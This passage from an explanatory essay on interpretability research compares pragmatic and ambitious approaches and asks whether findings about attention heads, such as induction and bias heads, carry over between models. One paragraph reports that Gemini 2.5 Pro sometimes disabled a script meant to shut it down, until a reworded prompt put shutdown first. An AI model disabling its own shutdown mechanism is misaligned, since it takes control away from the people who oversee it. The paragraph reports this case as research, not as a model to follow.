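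Google DeepMind also draws on its own experience with sparse autoencoders, the tool that Kissane and colleagues used to study heads. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they reconstruct a model's activations, and says it learned little from this about whether they were useful. It learned more from testing its prediction that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would generalise better to unfamiliar data. Mostly, they didn't. Nanda (2025) made the same case for concrete tasks in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

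Part of the approach is to try the simplest method first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown came first, and the model always complied, so they didn't need to look inside it.

Removing bias heads doesn't do especially well by this standard. In Islam and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, telling the model to avoid stereotypes worked better than removing heads, though combining the two worked best. A pragmatic researcher could reasonably use the combination without finding out why those heads mattered.

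*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the attempt to understand networks fully. Its main argument is that future models may be very different from current ones, and if nobody understands why a method works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. The essay compares relying on such a method to fixing software by changing settings at random until the problem goes away.

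The essay also argues that ambitious research can measure its progress. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests of whether a circuit explains a behaviour, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen heads to explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. OpenAI's more recent method explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels). The essay acknowledges that this comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI's researchers trained their models specifically to have simple circuits.

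One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because a network contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. The commenter added that if the goal is only to answer particular questions more reliably, it isn't clear how this differs from the pragmatic approach. By contrast, the blog post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that once task performance determines which projects continue, research that produces understanding gets neglected. That seems a real risk for the study of specialisation, since an explanation of why heads take on roles might not improve any current benchmark.

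A related programme, developmental interpretability, studies how structure forms during training. It includes Wang and colleagues' work on the complexity of heads. If researchers knew what causes a role to appear, they could say which changes to the data or architecture would alter it, and wouldn't have to examine every new model from scratch. The OpenAI essay mentions singular learning theory, the mathematics behind Wang and colleagues' complexity measure, as a possible route to explaining how models generalise.

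The two camps are closer than their essays' titles suggest, and much of their disagreement is about what additional researchers should work on. Google DeepMind calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want everyone to abandon it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the field's unsolved problems, and its authors include Nanda and others from Google DeepMind, as well as researchers from Anthropic and several universities.

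### Does a head found in one model predict anything about the next?

Whether researchers can do without a theory depends mainly on how well findings about one model apply to others. If they applied well, researchers could build up general knowledge by studying one model at a time. Otherwise, in the extreme case, each finding would hold only for the model it came from.

Trott argues that the field has no principled way to decide when a finding about one model applies to another, and proposes five ways in which heads in two models might correspond. They might have the same function, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, interact with other heads in the same way, or occupy the same region of the space of possible weights. For induction and previous-token heads, the evidence of correspondence varies across these five.

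| Respect | Evidence from different models |
|---|---|
| Function | Xu found induction heads whose removal destroyed the ability to continue repeated pairs in models from 124 million to a billion active parameters |
| Timing | Trott found that previous-token heads formed within a similar window in every Pythia run |
| Interaction | In three models, removing previous-token heads cut accuracy on induction to between 0% and 0.3% |
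| Depth | The strongest previous-token head was in layer 6 of 12, layer 3 of 12 and layer 5 of 24 in three models |
| Region of weight space | Trott proposes this but doesn't test it |

The number of heads carries over less well between models. Two heads did nearly all the induction in OLMo 1B, compared with about six in Pythia 1B. A head's index within its layer can't carry over to an independent training run, because of permutation symmetry.

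Xu's experiments include an apparent exception to this symmetry. Xu trained a small model six times to recall a code word, and in one run the task depended on four heads in the first layer. Removing the same-numbered heads from a second run lowered its accuracy from 53% to 25%, and Xu concludes that both runs use these heads. But there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads from a layer of 16, so the same four would be unlikely to take the role twice by chance. More likely, removing almost any four heads from the first layer harms the second run. Xu's random control for that run used later layers, so it can't rule this out.

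The "next model" may also be an updated version of the same model. When Xu followed a 124-million-parameter model as its training switched from one collection of web text to another, the same five heads remained the induction heads. But in *What Changed?*, the top gender heads were in different layers after debiasing and further training, so an old list of bias heads needs checking even when the model has only been updated.

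Patterns that hold across several models can still fail in the next. In three models with up to 410 million parameters, Xu could assign between 17% and 19% of the heads to a known type. A second method gave about 18% for two of those models, but it gave 4.7%, 25.8% and 27.3% for the three larger models. Nothing in the earlier data indicated where the 18% pattern would stop holding.

A theory can do better here because its assumptions show where it applies. For example, Ran-Milo's theorem about attention sinks covers only models whose attention weights add up to one, so anyone designing a model without this constraint would know not to rely on it. They couldn't learn this limit from data on existing softmax models, however much they had.

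Trott considers the objection that researchers won't need to generalise if they can automate the search and repeat it for every new model. He replies that a theory would still help to describe how models resemble each other. This is true, but it wouldn't persuade someone who only wants to fix one particular model. Automated searches are also practical for simple tasks. Trott and colleagues used about eight million interventions for the search and pilot stages across 16 combinations of model and task, or roughly half a million per combination. The harder problem is knowing what to search for. A search for the heads behind known stereotypes won't reveal a form of bias that nobody has thought to test for.

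*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that much of what the field produces doesn't transfer well, and argues that it is hard to know in advance what will. Researchers could find out by registering predictions about a model before anyone examines it, as He and colleagues did for the cost of their certificates. For a given stereotype, one group could extrapolate from earlier models to predict when the heads will form, at what depth, and how many there will be. Another could derive its predictions from how much the stereotype helps predict the training text. Nobody seems to have tried this for bias heads. If the second group did better, especially on a model with a new architecture, that would be good evidence the missing theory is worth having.
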